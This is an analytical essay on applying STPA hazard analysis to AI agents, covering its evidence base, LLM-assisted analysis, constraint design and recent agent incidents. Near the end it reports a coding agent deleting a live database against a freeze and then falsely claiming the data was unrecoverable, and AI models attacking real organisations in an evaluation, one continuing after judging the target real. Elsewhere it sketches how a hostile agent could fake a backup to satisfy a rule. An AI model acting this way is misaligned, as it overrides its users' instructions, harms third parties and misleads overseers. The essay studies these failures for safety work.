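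The article also makes a claim that doesn't depend on hindsight. Google's engineers analysed some of the company's most complex systems, spending a few engineer-weeks on each. They found hundreds of scenarios before these caused an outage, then fixed or mitigated them. This is encouraging, but because the engineers intervened, nobody can say how many of the scenarios would otherwise have occurred. There was also no comparison group of similar systems that engineers reviewed in some other way for the same number of weeks.

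Google's explanation of why STPA helps may be the most convincing part of its experience. In an account of its training courses, Google reports that most software developers design the path of commands thoughtfully but spend less time, if any, on the path of feedback. When its trainers introduce STPA to a new team, they frequently find that feedback is missing or inadequate. Drawing a control structure forces engineers to consider the feedback path. If engineers commonly neglect it, we would expect the method to find real problems in many systems, even without a reliable count of them.

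Google's evidence isn't independent of the method's developers either. Thomas co-wrote the report on the pilot and taught a workshop with Klein and Holthaus (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026). Two of the three instructors were from Google. The slides for a Google talk (USENIX, 2025) also include a chart of when engineers introduce and discover faults, which is adapted from Thomas's course materials and labelled a "coarse characterization".

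Google also uses a slightly different method from the one in the handbook. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two of the company's engineers describe adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. A company that followed the handbook exactly might need more time, and might find more or fewer hazards.

### Is it cheaper?

Some analyses are clearly small. In *STPA for program management* (2025), two facilitators and a programme owner analysed a scheme for choosing training material on generative AI. They met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 person-hours in total.

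But the work can grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with only 5 components and 20 commands. If analysts write one entry for each of the four ways a command can be unsafe, they get 80 unsafe control actions. Considering four types of scenario for each of those gives them 320 scenarios to write and keep up to date.

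STPA could still take less work than a fault tree analysis of the same system, as Leveson and Thomas say. But none of these figures is paired with one for an alternative method, and researchers are now building software for STPA largely because they find it laborious.

### Nobody knows how many hazards there are

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards with STPA, and another team using FMEA finds 25 of the same 40. STPA has clearly done better, but its 40 hazards are 80% of the total if the system has 50, and only 10% if it has 400. Nobody has the complete list, so a company can't tell from this comparison how many hazards are left to find.

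Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With two teams of analysts, the estimate of the total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of hazards that each team found and $m$ is the number that both found. If the teams found 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 in common, the estimate is $40 \times 30 / 20 = 60$. Together they found 50 different hazards, so about 10 should remain.

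The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are about equally easy to find, but neither assumption is likely to hold. Teams that have the same training and read the same documents tend to find and miss the same hazards. That makes $m$ larger and the estimate smaller, so the analysis looks more complete than it is. Hazards that neither team could have thought of do not affect the result.

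Another problem with counting is that analysts decide how finely to divide their findings. "The agent deletes a volume that somebody needs" could be one entry, or one for each department. A team can double its total without learning anything new about the system. For a useful comparison, somebody has to group the entries by underlying problem, discard those that couldn't happen, and consider how serious the rest are.

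### Different analysts get different results

Carlucci and colleagues conceded that other analysts would probably have found different hazards, but they regard such variation as normal for qualitative methods. They say these methods make judgements auditable rather than eliminating them. An outsider can look at a diagram and object that a team is missing, but only if they know the team exists. An analyst who left it out by accident probably hasn't recorded a reason.

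Google's experience suggests that the analysts' skill matters a lot. Its trainers found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, in large part because choosing the right level of detail is hard. A diagram that treats the whole company as one controller won't show that the finance and platform teams never talk to each other, while analysts who try to include every script and database may never finish.

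This makes it risky to apply results from experts to a company whose staff have just learned the method. It also weakens any comparison that uses only one team per method, because the difference between two STPA teams could be as large as the difference between STPA and HAZOP.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* proposes a trial that AI companies could run themselves. One or two people would analyse a single threat, compare their findings with the risks the company had already identified, and record the time they spent. The paper does not compare its own STPA with an unstructured analysis. The trial would be more informative if several people did the analysis separately, so that the company could see how much their results differed.

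### Can a language model do the analysis?

Language models seem well suited to some of this work, because they can handle the repetitive task of filling in tables and their training covers far more kinds of system than any one engineer has read about. But the early results were poor. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues' case study of STPA with ChatGPT found the results unreliable without human intervention. They also cite two other early evaluations, in which about half of the output or less was correct. These studies date from the period of GPT-4 and earlier models, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

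Raeisdanaei and colleagues built free software in which engineers define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. GPT-4o receives the diagram as an image, along with the lists of losses and hazards, and writes unsafe control actions and loss scenarios for an engineer to review. They tested the software on the aircraft brake example from Leveson and Thomas's handbook and asked people familiar with STPA to rate the output.

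| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The results in the second row look almost too good, and the examples suggest that the raters were generous. The researchers had included a few hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to these. One scenario reads, in full, "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the diagram showed an aircraft's wheel brakes. The satellite statement may be true, but it would not help anyone design a brake or explain why the error would occur.

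Some links between entries are also doubtful. One of the first five unsafe control actions is that a computer does not switch on automatic braking "when required". The model linked this to aircraft flying too close together, which has little to do with wheel brakes.

The software did better at the narrower task of deciding whether a given hazard could lead to a given loss. Across 75 hazard-loss pairs from five systems, it found every link recorded in the handbook, though it also proposed others. At least one of those extra links seems right. The handbook lists a hazard in which a non-patient receives unnecessary radiation and a loss that covers injury to non-patients, but it does not link the two.

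Raeisdanaei and colleagues call their case study very small and acknowledge that GPT-4o may have been trained on the handbook. The ratings also measure only how much of the output was good, so they can't show which hazards the model left out. An engineer would most need to know about those omissions before relying on the model.

### Applying STPA to the tool

*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, from July 2026, describes a tool that reduces one kind of omission. A language model first proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and way the command could be unsafe, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. But if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the software creates no slots for it.

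The researchers tried the tool on an automatic braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, using models from five companies. Given the same systems and instructions, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183, which is another reason not to treat a count as a measure of coverage.

They then had the tool analyse its own design, and compared the results with 29 principles they had written for such tools. Of these, 21 concern the analysis itself, such as making every constraint measurable, and 8 concern the system around it, such as logging every call to a model. A program searched the results for keywords that indicated each principle. GPT-4o and its smaller version together covered 12 of the 21 and 3 of the 8, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 and all 8.

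The researchers describe this as the stronger models "recovering" the principles from the tool's design, which is generous because the models' instructions contained all 29. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because models given the same text almost never mentioned the eight machinery principles when the system was a car's brakes. When the researchers removed all the principles from the instructions, the weaker pair mentioned more of the eight, an average of 4.7 over three runs compared with 3.0 when the principles were included. They ran that check only on the weaker pair, so it is harder to tell how much the stronger pair worked out for itself.

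Another experiment used 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a safety standard. Adding the 21 principles to the instructions raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. This is useful to anyone building such a tool, but the experiment tested whether the tool avoids known bad habits rather than whether it finds unknown hazards. The researchers also say that no practising safety engineers scored the analyses or the requests, and they consider such scoring the most important validation still missing.

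### Would the analyst share the agent's gaps?

If a company uses the same model as both agent and analyst, the analyst might miss whatever the agent misses. How serious this is depends on whether the gap is in the model's general knowledge or in the local facts somebody gave it.

Giving the analyst different documents helps it find local facts, such as the finance team's quarterly audit, but using a different model does not. A second copy of the agent's model can find the finance team if it receives the records of who has read each volume, but even a model from another company can't find the team from the inventory alone.

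*Who Analyses the Analyser?* gives a small example by comparing analyses based on shorter and longer descriptions of the same tool. The 66-word description didn't mention that several models vote on the results, and the analysis based on it contained nothing about the hazards of that voting. With the 490-word description, the same pair of models covered all eight machinery principles, up from four. The researchers point out that part of the increase probably came from the models writing more.

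Gaps in general knowledge are different because an analyst built on the same model as the agent can share them. Suppose that deleting a volume on some storage service also deletes its stored copies, and that the model has not learned this. The agent deletes the volume because it expects to be able to restore the data. The analyst marks "recoverable copy exists" in its table and concludes that the deletion is safe. More documents about the finance team would not help, but a storage engineer or another model might notice the mistake. A model can also omit something it has learned, and a second copy with similar instructions may omit it too.

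The study's scores allow a rough check of whether models miss the same things. In one experiment, four models from three companies analysed the tool under identical conditions.

| Model | Principles covered (of 21) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 |
| All four together | 17 |

The other three models added nothing to what Claude Sonnet 4 had covered, and all four missed the same four principles. If their misses had been unrelated, the expected number of principles that all four missed would have been

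$$21 \times \frac{12}{21} \times \frac{9}{21} \times \frac{6}{21} \times \frac{4}{21} \approx 0.3$$

The ecologists' formula underestimates the total here, as one would expect. In the earlier test, Claude Opus 4.8 covered 17 of the 21 principles and Claude Sonnet 4 covered 16. Together they covered 18, so they had 15 in common. The formula estimates a total of $17 \times 16 / 15 \approx 18$, which suggests that the two models had found everything, although they had missed three.

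This doesn't prove that the models share blind spots about hazards. Some of the principles concern conduct, such as not referring to earlier conversations, and a keyword search may find few traces of them in an analysis. All the models would then appear to miss them for that reason alone. The scores also come from a list that the researchers wrote, not from harmful effects that an agent had failed to predict, so they don't measure how much an agent's blind spots overlap with its analyst's.

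To measure that overlap, researchers could use a test environment whose hidden rules they know, such as Gupta and colleagues' copy of ServiceNow. They would record which harmful effects an agent failed to predict, then ask AI analysts, some built on the agent's model and some on other models, to look for hazards in the same setup. If the analysts built on the agent's model missed more of those effects than equally capable analysts built on other models, this would be evidence of a shared gap. Repeating the test after adding the workflow rules to the analysts' documents would show how many of the misses came from not knowing those rules.

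## Can designers foresee effects that the deployed agent cannot represent?

Leveson and Thomas write that engineers using STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development, whereas previously people found them only once a system was in operation. Barrett and colleagues, who also favour the method, say that to their knowledge no hazard analysis technique can guarantee finding every hazard. These claims are compatible, since a method can find some hazards without finding all of them. An effect that nobody knows about is much harder to foresee than one that someone outside the design team knows about. For example, the storage agent has no information about the finance team's audit, and the platform team may have none either, but the finance team knows about it.

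The table sorts effects by whether the agent and the designers represent them. "Designers" here includes the analysts and anyone they consult.

| | Designers represent the effect | Designers do not represent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent represents it** | Analysts can check whether the agent acts properly on what it knows | Analysts can make sure the agent has a way to report the effect and that somebody must respond |
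| **Agent does not represent it** | Analysts can write a constraint or get the missing fact to the agent | Analysts can only rely on constraints that also cover causes they never listed |

When a running service is attached to a volume, both the platform team and the agent can represent the effect of deleting the volume. The team knows that the deletion would interrupt the service, and the agent's inventory lists the service. The agent might still delete the volume because its instructions put free space first, so analysts have to examine how it decides.

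An agent can also know more than its designers. Suppose it reads in a file that a university downloads the data every January, which nobody on the platform team knows. Although the analysts couldn't have listed the university, they could have noticed when drawing the control structure that the agent had no way to report what it had learned. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI refuses a command because it recognises a hazard its overseers missed.

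The finance team's records are the standard case for STPA, in which the designers can represent an effect that the agent can't. STPA is most promising in such cases, but only if someone consults the finance team during the analysis.

Designers cannot give an example from their own system of an effect that neither they nor the agent represents, because by writing it down they would represent it, but we can invent one for someone else's system. For example, a contractor who left the company two years ago might have given her access key to a colleague at another firm, whose program still reads one of the volumes. Perrow's unforeseeable accidents are also effects of this kind.

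### An argument for coverage

The argument that designers can deal with unrepresented effects goes roughly like this:

1. Designers know, or can find out, facts about the deployment that nobody gives the agent.
2. Their analysis starts from losses, so they don't have to list everything the agent might do.
3. A constraint can prevent a loss without naming its cause.
4. So designers can prevent some harm that the agent can't represent, including some that they haven't thought of either.

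Designers often have local facts that the agent lacks, such as who reads a storage volume, but they have much less of an advantage in general knowledge. Barrett and colleagues note that control can be undermined when an AI's knowledge is broader and deeper than that of its human controllers, and a language model may have more knowledge of storage systems than the people analysing one. Only real incidents can show how often the designers had the fact that mattered.

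Starting from losses helps because analysts can describe a dangerous state without knowing how the system would get there. Leveson and Thomas tell them to word hazards broadly enough to cover technical failures, design errors, flawed requirements and human procedures alike. Their example is an aircraft that flies into the ground while under control. People looking only for failed technical functions may miss this hazard, because every function may be working. Analysts still have to list actions in step 3, where they go through the agent's commands one by one. This is manageable for a storage agent with three commands.

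The claim about constraints is the most interesting, because if it were false, designers could protect only against causes they had listed. It is easy to accept for high-level constraints. The requirement that aircraft stay a minimum distance apart applies whether a controller's mistake, a pilot's mistake or something nobody has thought of brings them together. But somebody has to turn that requirement into a rule or a device, which might work only against the causes its designers had in mind.

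### Leaving out the unlisted user

We can test this with the storage agent's context table, which had three variables: whether a running service is attached ($S$), whether an unlisted user depends on the data ($U$), and whether a recoverable copy exists ($C$). Deletion led to the hazard of unrecoverable data (H-1) in three of the eight contexts.

If the analysts had never thought of unlisted users, they would be left with four rows. The last column shows what they would have found if they had considered the finance team.

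| Running service attached? | Recoverable copy exists? | Analysts' verdict on deletion | Verdict if an unlisted user needs the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| Yes | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| No | No | Safe | **Unsafe** |

The analysts mark one row unsafe. The bottom row, which they mark safe, covers both a volume that nobody needs and the finance team's volume, but the table doesn't show the difference. The analysts followed the method correctly and still missed the same distinction as the agent.

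The outcome depends on the rule they choose. Here is how four possible rules perform in the original eight contexts, three unsafe and five safe with respect to H-1.

| Rule for the agent | Unsafe contexts let through | Safe contexts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the four-row table | 1 | 0 |
| Delete only if no service is attached | 1 | 2 |
| Delete only if a recoverable copy exists | 0 | 1 |
| Delete only if no service is attached and a recoverable copy exists | 0 | 3 |

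Neither following the four-row table nor checking for attached services stops the agent from deleting the finance team's records. Requiring a recoverable copy before deletion does, even though the analysts who wrote that rule had never heard of the finance team. The rule also blocks one safe deletion, that of a volume that nobody needs and nobody has copied.

The copy rule works because of the form of the hazard. Data are unrecoverable only if there is no copy, whoever needs them. We can add as many further users $N_1, \dots, N_k$ as we like, including the contractor's colleague with the old key, and it remains true that

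$$(S \lor U \lor N_1 \lor \dots \lor N_k) \land \neg C \;\Rightarrow\; \neg C$$

H-1 can occur only when there is no recoverable copy, so a rule that forbids deletion without one prevents it in every context. This proves the claim about constraints for at least one hazard.

The proof covers only gaps in the list of people who need the data, not gaps in the analysts' understanding of copies. If deleting a volume on this service also deletes its stored copies, the agent can find a copy, obey the rule and still destroy all the data. More generally, a constraint can protect against unnamed causes if they can do harm only through a condition that the constraint controls.

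The rule also does not prevent interruptions to a running service while somebody restores its data. That is a reason to require both conditions, even though requiring both blocks two more of the safe contexts.

Counting contexts can understate how many useful deletions the rule blocks. If a company has 1,000 volumes that nobody needs and has copied only 100 of them, the rule blocks 900 useful deletions. The company could copy the other 900 first, but the copies also take up space, so it would need cheaper storage for them or a date for discarding them.

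In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi and colleagues propose a constraint of the same kind for their calendar agent. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to a colleague. The constraint treats the details of every event, and anything derived from them, as private to the people invited to it. The colleague wasn't invited to the appointment, so the email can't include anything about it unless the user allows it. This works without anyone recognising that the appointment is sensitive, whereas a second language model checking outgoing emails would have to infer that from the title.

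Doshi and colleagues tested this on a formal model of the agent's tools, using a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the constraints, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This is a guarantee for that model and sequence length, but it covers only the hazards that somebody had defined for the program to look for.

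### A loss that nobody listed

Suppose a former customer asks the company to erase her personal data, and the law requires the company to comply. The data are on a volume that the storage agent manages. Under the copy rule, the agent deletes the volume if a recoverable copy exists and otherwise leaves it alone, so her data survive in either case.

So the rule that protected the finance team from a cause nobody had considered also guarantees that the company breaks the law. The analysts had listed lost business records, interrupted services and leaked sensitive information, but none of these covers the customer's complaint, because the company fails in its duty even if nobody ever looks at the data.

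More care in the later steps wouldn't have helped, because Thomas's procedure derives the variables from the wording of the hazards. If one analyst had suggested a variable for data that the company must erase, the others could have shown that it made no difference to H-1 and removed it. So when analysts omit a loss, the procedure also excludes the variables that would have revealed the omission.

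Once somebody adds the loss, the method works again. The analysts record the hazard that the storage system keeps personal data the company must erase, and they find that the copy rule leads to it. They can then add an exception to the rule for erasure orders, which must remove the volume and all its copies. If the finance team needs the same records for its audit, both deleting and keeping them are hazardous, and somebody with the authority has to settle the conflict.

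*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* claims that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that they have missed no significant risk. That may be right, but it would show only that a systematic method is necessary, not that it is sufficient. The storage analysis was systematic, and most reviewers would have found its list of three losses reasonable. Designers can guard against a listed loss without knowing all its causes, but they would avoid an unlisted one only by luck.

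### Must a good controller contain a model?

A theorem seems to rule out the copy rule's success. W. Ross Ashby, whose four conditions for control Leveson adopted, wrote a paper with Roger Conant titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." If that is true, a rule that protects the finance team's records would have to contain a model of the finance team, and the copy rule doesn't.

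Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved something much weaker than this suggests. They consider a system in which various events can occur and a regulator that responds to each one. The event and the response together determine an outcome. They call regulation successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k) \log p(z_k)$$

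Here $p(z_k)$ is the probability of outcome $z_k$. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as outcomes become less predictable.

The proof is short. Take a regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy, and suppose that it sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the outcome that is already more common would make the outcomes more predictable and lower the entropy. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so this can't happen. All the responses that the regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it might as well pick one of them and stick to it. This leaves a fixed rule that assigns one response to each event:

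$$h: S \to R$$

In this formula, $S$ is the set of events in the system and $R$ is the set of responses. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

A storage agent that never deletes anything keeps each volume whether or not somebody needs the data. No needed data are ever lost, so the entropy of the outcomes is zero and the agent counts as an optimal regulator. Its rule assigns "keep" to both cases, which makes it a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, though it contains no information about who needs what. Defining success as low entropy is also odd, because if somebody needed every volume, an agent that deleted them all would do equally well. Losing the data every time is as predictable as never losing them.

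The theorem does not cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some regulators are equally successful without being models, and call these unnecessarily complex. An example would be an agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to keep needed data on one disk or move it safely to another.

Later writers have criticized the gap between the title and the proof. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, said the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of an internal model is broad enough to include systems that don't use one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings, so it doesn't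 seem immediately useful for neural networks.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a replacement for the original theorem. They start with a set of acceptable states, such as a room between 19 and 25 degrees. An agent counts as a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, it and its surroundings stay within that set for ever. They show that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as new input arrives.

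This holds for a wider range of agents than the original, although only for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. But the observer supplies the beliefs, and a different observer might attribute different ones to the same agent. The model may also be trivial, which Virgo and colleagues need to allow because researchers have built many simple artificial agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. An observer could presumably credit the agent that never deletes anything with a single unchanging belief consistent with any number of users.

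Neither theorem conflicts with the copy rule, and neither shows that an agent must represent the finance team to avoid harming it. Without information about the team, the agent can't both stay safe and free as much space as possible, but the table of contexts already shows this. A designer can make up for the agent's ignorance with a cruder rule, but the agent will then miss some useful deletions.

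### The analysts have a model too

A control structure is a model, so analysts can leave things out of it, just as the agent does. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it emphasises some aspects of the world at the expense of others. It does not usually capture physical relationships, such as which components are close together or how a fire would spread. A diagram might show the storage service sending data to two separate backups without showing that both are in the same room. An analyst could then mark a volume "recoverable copy exists" even though one fire would destroy the volume and both backups.

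Analysts also simplify on purpose. Carlucci and colleagues reduced a company to three controllers because a full model would have been too dense to work with. They recommend treating their loss scenarios as candidates rather than a complete list, partly because using a language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

A defender of STPA can reply that the analysts' model can be incomplete, as long as it includes some of what the agent's model leaves out. People can also correct the analysts' model. Leveson and Thomas let analysts begin with an incomplete control structure and fill in the gaps as they find them, and the finance team can look at a diagram and point out that their team is missing from it. An agent halfway through a deletion usually can't consult people in this way.

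This is a good reason to do the analysis, but it doesn't show that the analysis will find every effect the agent misses. The benefit depends on how much the analysts' model differs from the agent's. Analysts who work only from the inventory, or who use a language model with the same blind spots as the agent, will add little. A company's best response to this objection is probably to send someone to talk to the teams missing from the diagram.

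### Effects beyond the boundary

Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around the parts that designers have some control over, but the effects of an agent's actions can spread much further. Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary at the edge of the company. They explain that the theft of an AI model harms its developer, but may also lead to the model's uncontrolled spread, which harms society. They left out society's losses because mixing them with the company's would have made the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anybody could act on.

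The usual answer is that the system boundary limits which hazards the analysis covers, but not which losses. The analysis can include a loss far outside the boundary, as when wind carries a radioactive release to a city, as long as the designers can prevent the hazard that leads to it. This is a strong answer for a single agent, because anything it does through its tools begins with a command inside the boundary, even if the damage happens outside.

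Hazard analysis is weaker when harm comes from many systems together. Suppose that 50 companies each have a storage agent, and all the agents discover that the same provider offers the cheapest backups at midnight. Each company's analysts conclude that moving data there is safe, which is true if only one company does it. But 50 simultaneous transfers overload the provider, and some backups fail. No single company controls the hazard, so none would have included it in its analysis. Barrett and colleagues' study excludes harm from interactions between separate AI systems. The provider or a regulator could analyze this hazard, but someone would first have to decide that it was their job.

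### People who aren't in the room

The former customer whose data the company failed to erase was not a stakeholder in the storage analysis. She had left, nobody invited her to take part, and she had no reason to know that the company planned to use an agent. Leveson and Thomas say that stakeholders must identify the losses, and that management, government regulations or customers may define them. People outside these groups depend on someone else to identify their losses.

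Doshi and colleagues try to address this by asking analysts to list indirect stakeholders as well as users. The calendar agent's indirect stakeholders are the other people invited to an event. They value timely news, so one loss is hearing late that an event has moved.

This brings absent people into the analysis, but only through the analysts' guesses about what those people want. The analysts then decide which losses are important enough to address, which gives them a lot of power over people who can't object. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon's guideline goes further by having analysts consult the people affected. For the storage agent, privacy law could also have alerted analysts to the customer's interests, because legislators had already thought about people in the customer's position. An analyst who checked each of the company's legal duties would probably have found the missing loss.

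These sources are little help with harms that are new, or that fall on people who haven't organised or complained. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording losses that analysts deliberately exclude, so that outsiders can challenge the decision, but analysts can't record a loss that nobody thought of.

### Agents that can do almost anything

Doshi and colleagues limit their work to agents with a specific task. They argue that a general-purpose agent is hard to secure because its scope is so wide that people struggle to say precisely what it must not do. Their calendar agent has three tools, for listing events, changing an event and sending an email.

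They also argue that the danger comes less from individual tool calls than from how calls combine, since the result of one can affect all the later ones. A general agent can combine calls in far more ways than a narrow one. With three tools, an agent can make a sequence of five calls in $3^5 = 243$ ways. With 50 tools, it can do so in $50^5$, or more than 300 million, without counting differences in what it writes in each call. If a coding agent has a tool that runs any command on a computer, the number of tools hardly matters.

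Analysts can group actions by their effect. For aircraft, Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with broad actions, such as a climb, and leaving individual buttons and levers for later. An agent might delete a volume with a standard command, with a script it has written or by asking another program to do it. Analysts can treat all of these as one action, "delete a volume", and apply the constraint where the request reaches the storage service.

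This works where the company can control access, but it does not work well for effects that spread through people. If a general-purpose agent tells an administrator that a volume is obsolete and the administrator deletes it, the order comes from an authorised person. The copy rule would still protect the data if it applied to administrators too, but the analysts would need a separate constraint for every other kind of harm that a misleading message could cause, and that list has no natural end. Designers can therefore protect particular resources, such as storage, money or access rights, from a general-purpose agent, but it is hard to see how they could show that they had covered everything it might do.

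### When the agent is more capable than its overseers believe

Designers base their constraints partly on what they think the agent can do. Suppose they block the storage agent's delete command and assume this protects the data. A more capable agent, under pressure to free space, might notice that it can shrink a volume until the contents no longer fit. It could do this without intending harm, because it may know no more about the finance team than the less capable agent did.

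One hazard that Carlucci and colleagues list is that safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. They derive two constraints. The safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities at all times. If they fall behind, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can handle. Like the copy rule, these constraints don't name the cause, so they apply to abilities that nobody has predicted. But they depend on measuring the model's capabilities, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. A storage service can check the copy rule by testing whether a backup restores, whereas an evaluation of a model can miss an ability.

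Barrett and colleagues offer a more hopeful comparison. A chief executive controls an organisation of thousands of people who together know and can do far more than any one person, and engineers have applied STPA to some systems of this sort. But they caution that an AI may differ from an organisation in its speed, in how hard it pushes towards a goal and in how widely it can deceive. Copies of one model may also lack the individual reasons that an executive's many employees have for reporting trouble.

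Barrett and colleagues suggest that trying to draw the control structure of an AI far more capable than people could be useful even if the AI turned out to be uncontrollable, because the designers might realise that they shouldn't build it. That would be a success for hazard analysis, but it wouldn't mean that the analysis had identified the system's effects.

### When the agent works against the controls

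An agent that deliberately causes harm represents that harm, so the harm is not an unrepresented effect. But designers rarely know for certain whether an agent is hostile, and a rule that is good enough for an honest agent may be useless against a hostile one.

Suppose a rule fails in one context out of a thousand. An honest agent that encounters contexts at random will cause about one loss per thousand deletions. A hostile agent can search for that context and use it every time. Doshi and colleagues make a similar point about filters that catch most attacks, since a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once. Unlisted contexts and small errors in a constraint are therefore much more dangerous with a hostile agent.

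STPA leaves the controller's beliefs out of the context of an unsafe control action. Deleting the only copy of needed data is unsafe whether the agent is ignorant, careless or malicious, so the analysts can keep the same table. If the agent may be malicious, they must also check whether it can influence the variables in the rule, which hardly matters with an honest agent. A storage agent that can create backups could satisfy the copy rule by making an empty file and labelling it as a copy of the finance team's records. To prevent this, the storage service would have to restore the copy and compare it with the original before accepting the deletion.

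## What do recent agent incidents show about whose model was wrong?

The empty file labelled as a backup is an invented example, but agents have also done real damage, which companies have since described in some detail. An analyst applying CAST, the accident-analysis method built on STAMP, to an agent would ask which constraint the agent broke, what the agent and its designers each assumed, and what feedback could have corrected either of them. Most of the answers come from the companies involved, which have an interest in how they look.

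### A coding agent and a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which wrote and ran code based on his descriptions. SaaStr reports that after nine days the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told him that nobody could recover the data, but he was able to recover it.

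Replit and its customer SaaStr agree on the most important fact about the design, that different versions of the app shared a single database. SaaStr writes that it never expected the preview and development versions to do so. Replit later acknowledged, in an announcement whose opening the news aggregator PulseAugur reproduces, that until then its apps had used one database for both development and live customer data.

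The agent had the freeze instruction, so missing information can't explain why it violated the freeze. It is less clear whether the agent believed the data was live. SaaStr says the agent "panicked" when its queries came back empty, which gives the order of events but not how the agent understood them. It may have concluded that the database held nothing worth keeping, or it may not have considered the question.

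The false statement about recovery looks more like a gap in the agent's process model. SaaStr says in one place that the agent "lied", and in another that it lacked access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up the answer or not known the options. The Stack quotes Replit's description of a rollback that covers "any database changes", so the feature was documented. But ignorance explains only why the agent did not offer the rollback, not why it said it had destroyed every version. If it had no information about backups, it should have said that it didn't know.

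Lemkin's own process model was also wrong. He had ordered a freeze, but SaaStr later concluded that Replit's architecture made a freeze impossible to enforce. The order went to the agent and would work only if the agent followed it.

An ordinary STPA would almost certainly have identified this hazard. Anyone drawing the control structure would have had to connect the agent and the app's real users to the same database, and "the agent deletes data when live users depend on them" is about the first hazard an analyst would list. This judgement relies little on hindsight, because programmers had long kept development and live data apart, and some Replit users were asking for separate databases in January 2025. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that sharing one database had made changes simpler. Analysts doing an STPA would have weighed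 that convenience against a listed loss.

According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable", said it "should never be possible" and promised a postmortem. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database, which protects the live data even if the agent's model of the system is wrong. SaaStr doubts, however, that Replit's changes would enforce a freeze.

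### Targets that nobody thought were real

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a much clearer case of a false process model. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could break into computers, using made-up companies in an environment that was meant to be closed. The instructions said that this was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the environment. In three of these exercises, models broke into the systems of real organisations.

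The models started with a false picture that they got from the designers, who shared it. Realistic-looking targets did little to correct it, because such exercises deliberately include realistic details. As the evidence accumulated, however, the three models responded in different ways.

| Model | What it took to be true later on | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company was real | Continued the attack in all four runs |
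| Claude Mythos 5 | Everything was simulated, after some doubt | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems |
| An internal research model | The target was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 first noted that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. When real computers began running the software, it mistook them for part of the exercise. The feedback was correct, but the controller, Mythos 5, misinterpreted it. One of those computers belonged to a security company that the model did not know existed. The harm to that company was an unrepresented effect, even though the model had earlier described the danger in general terms.

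Opus 4.7 formed a more accurate picture than its designers had. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic later uses this reasoning to explain every run in which a model recognised a real system and carried on, a broader claim than its own description of the four runs supports.

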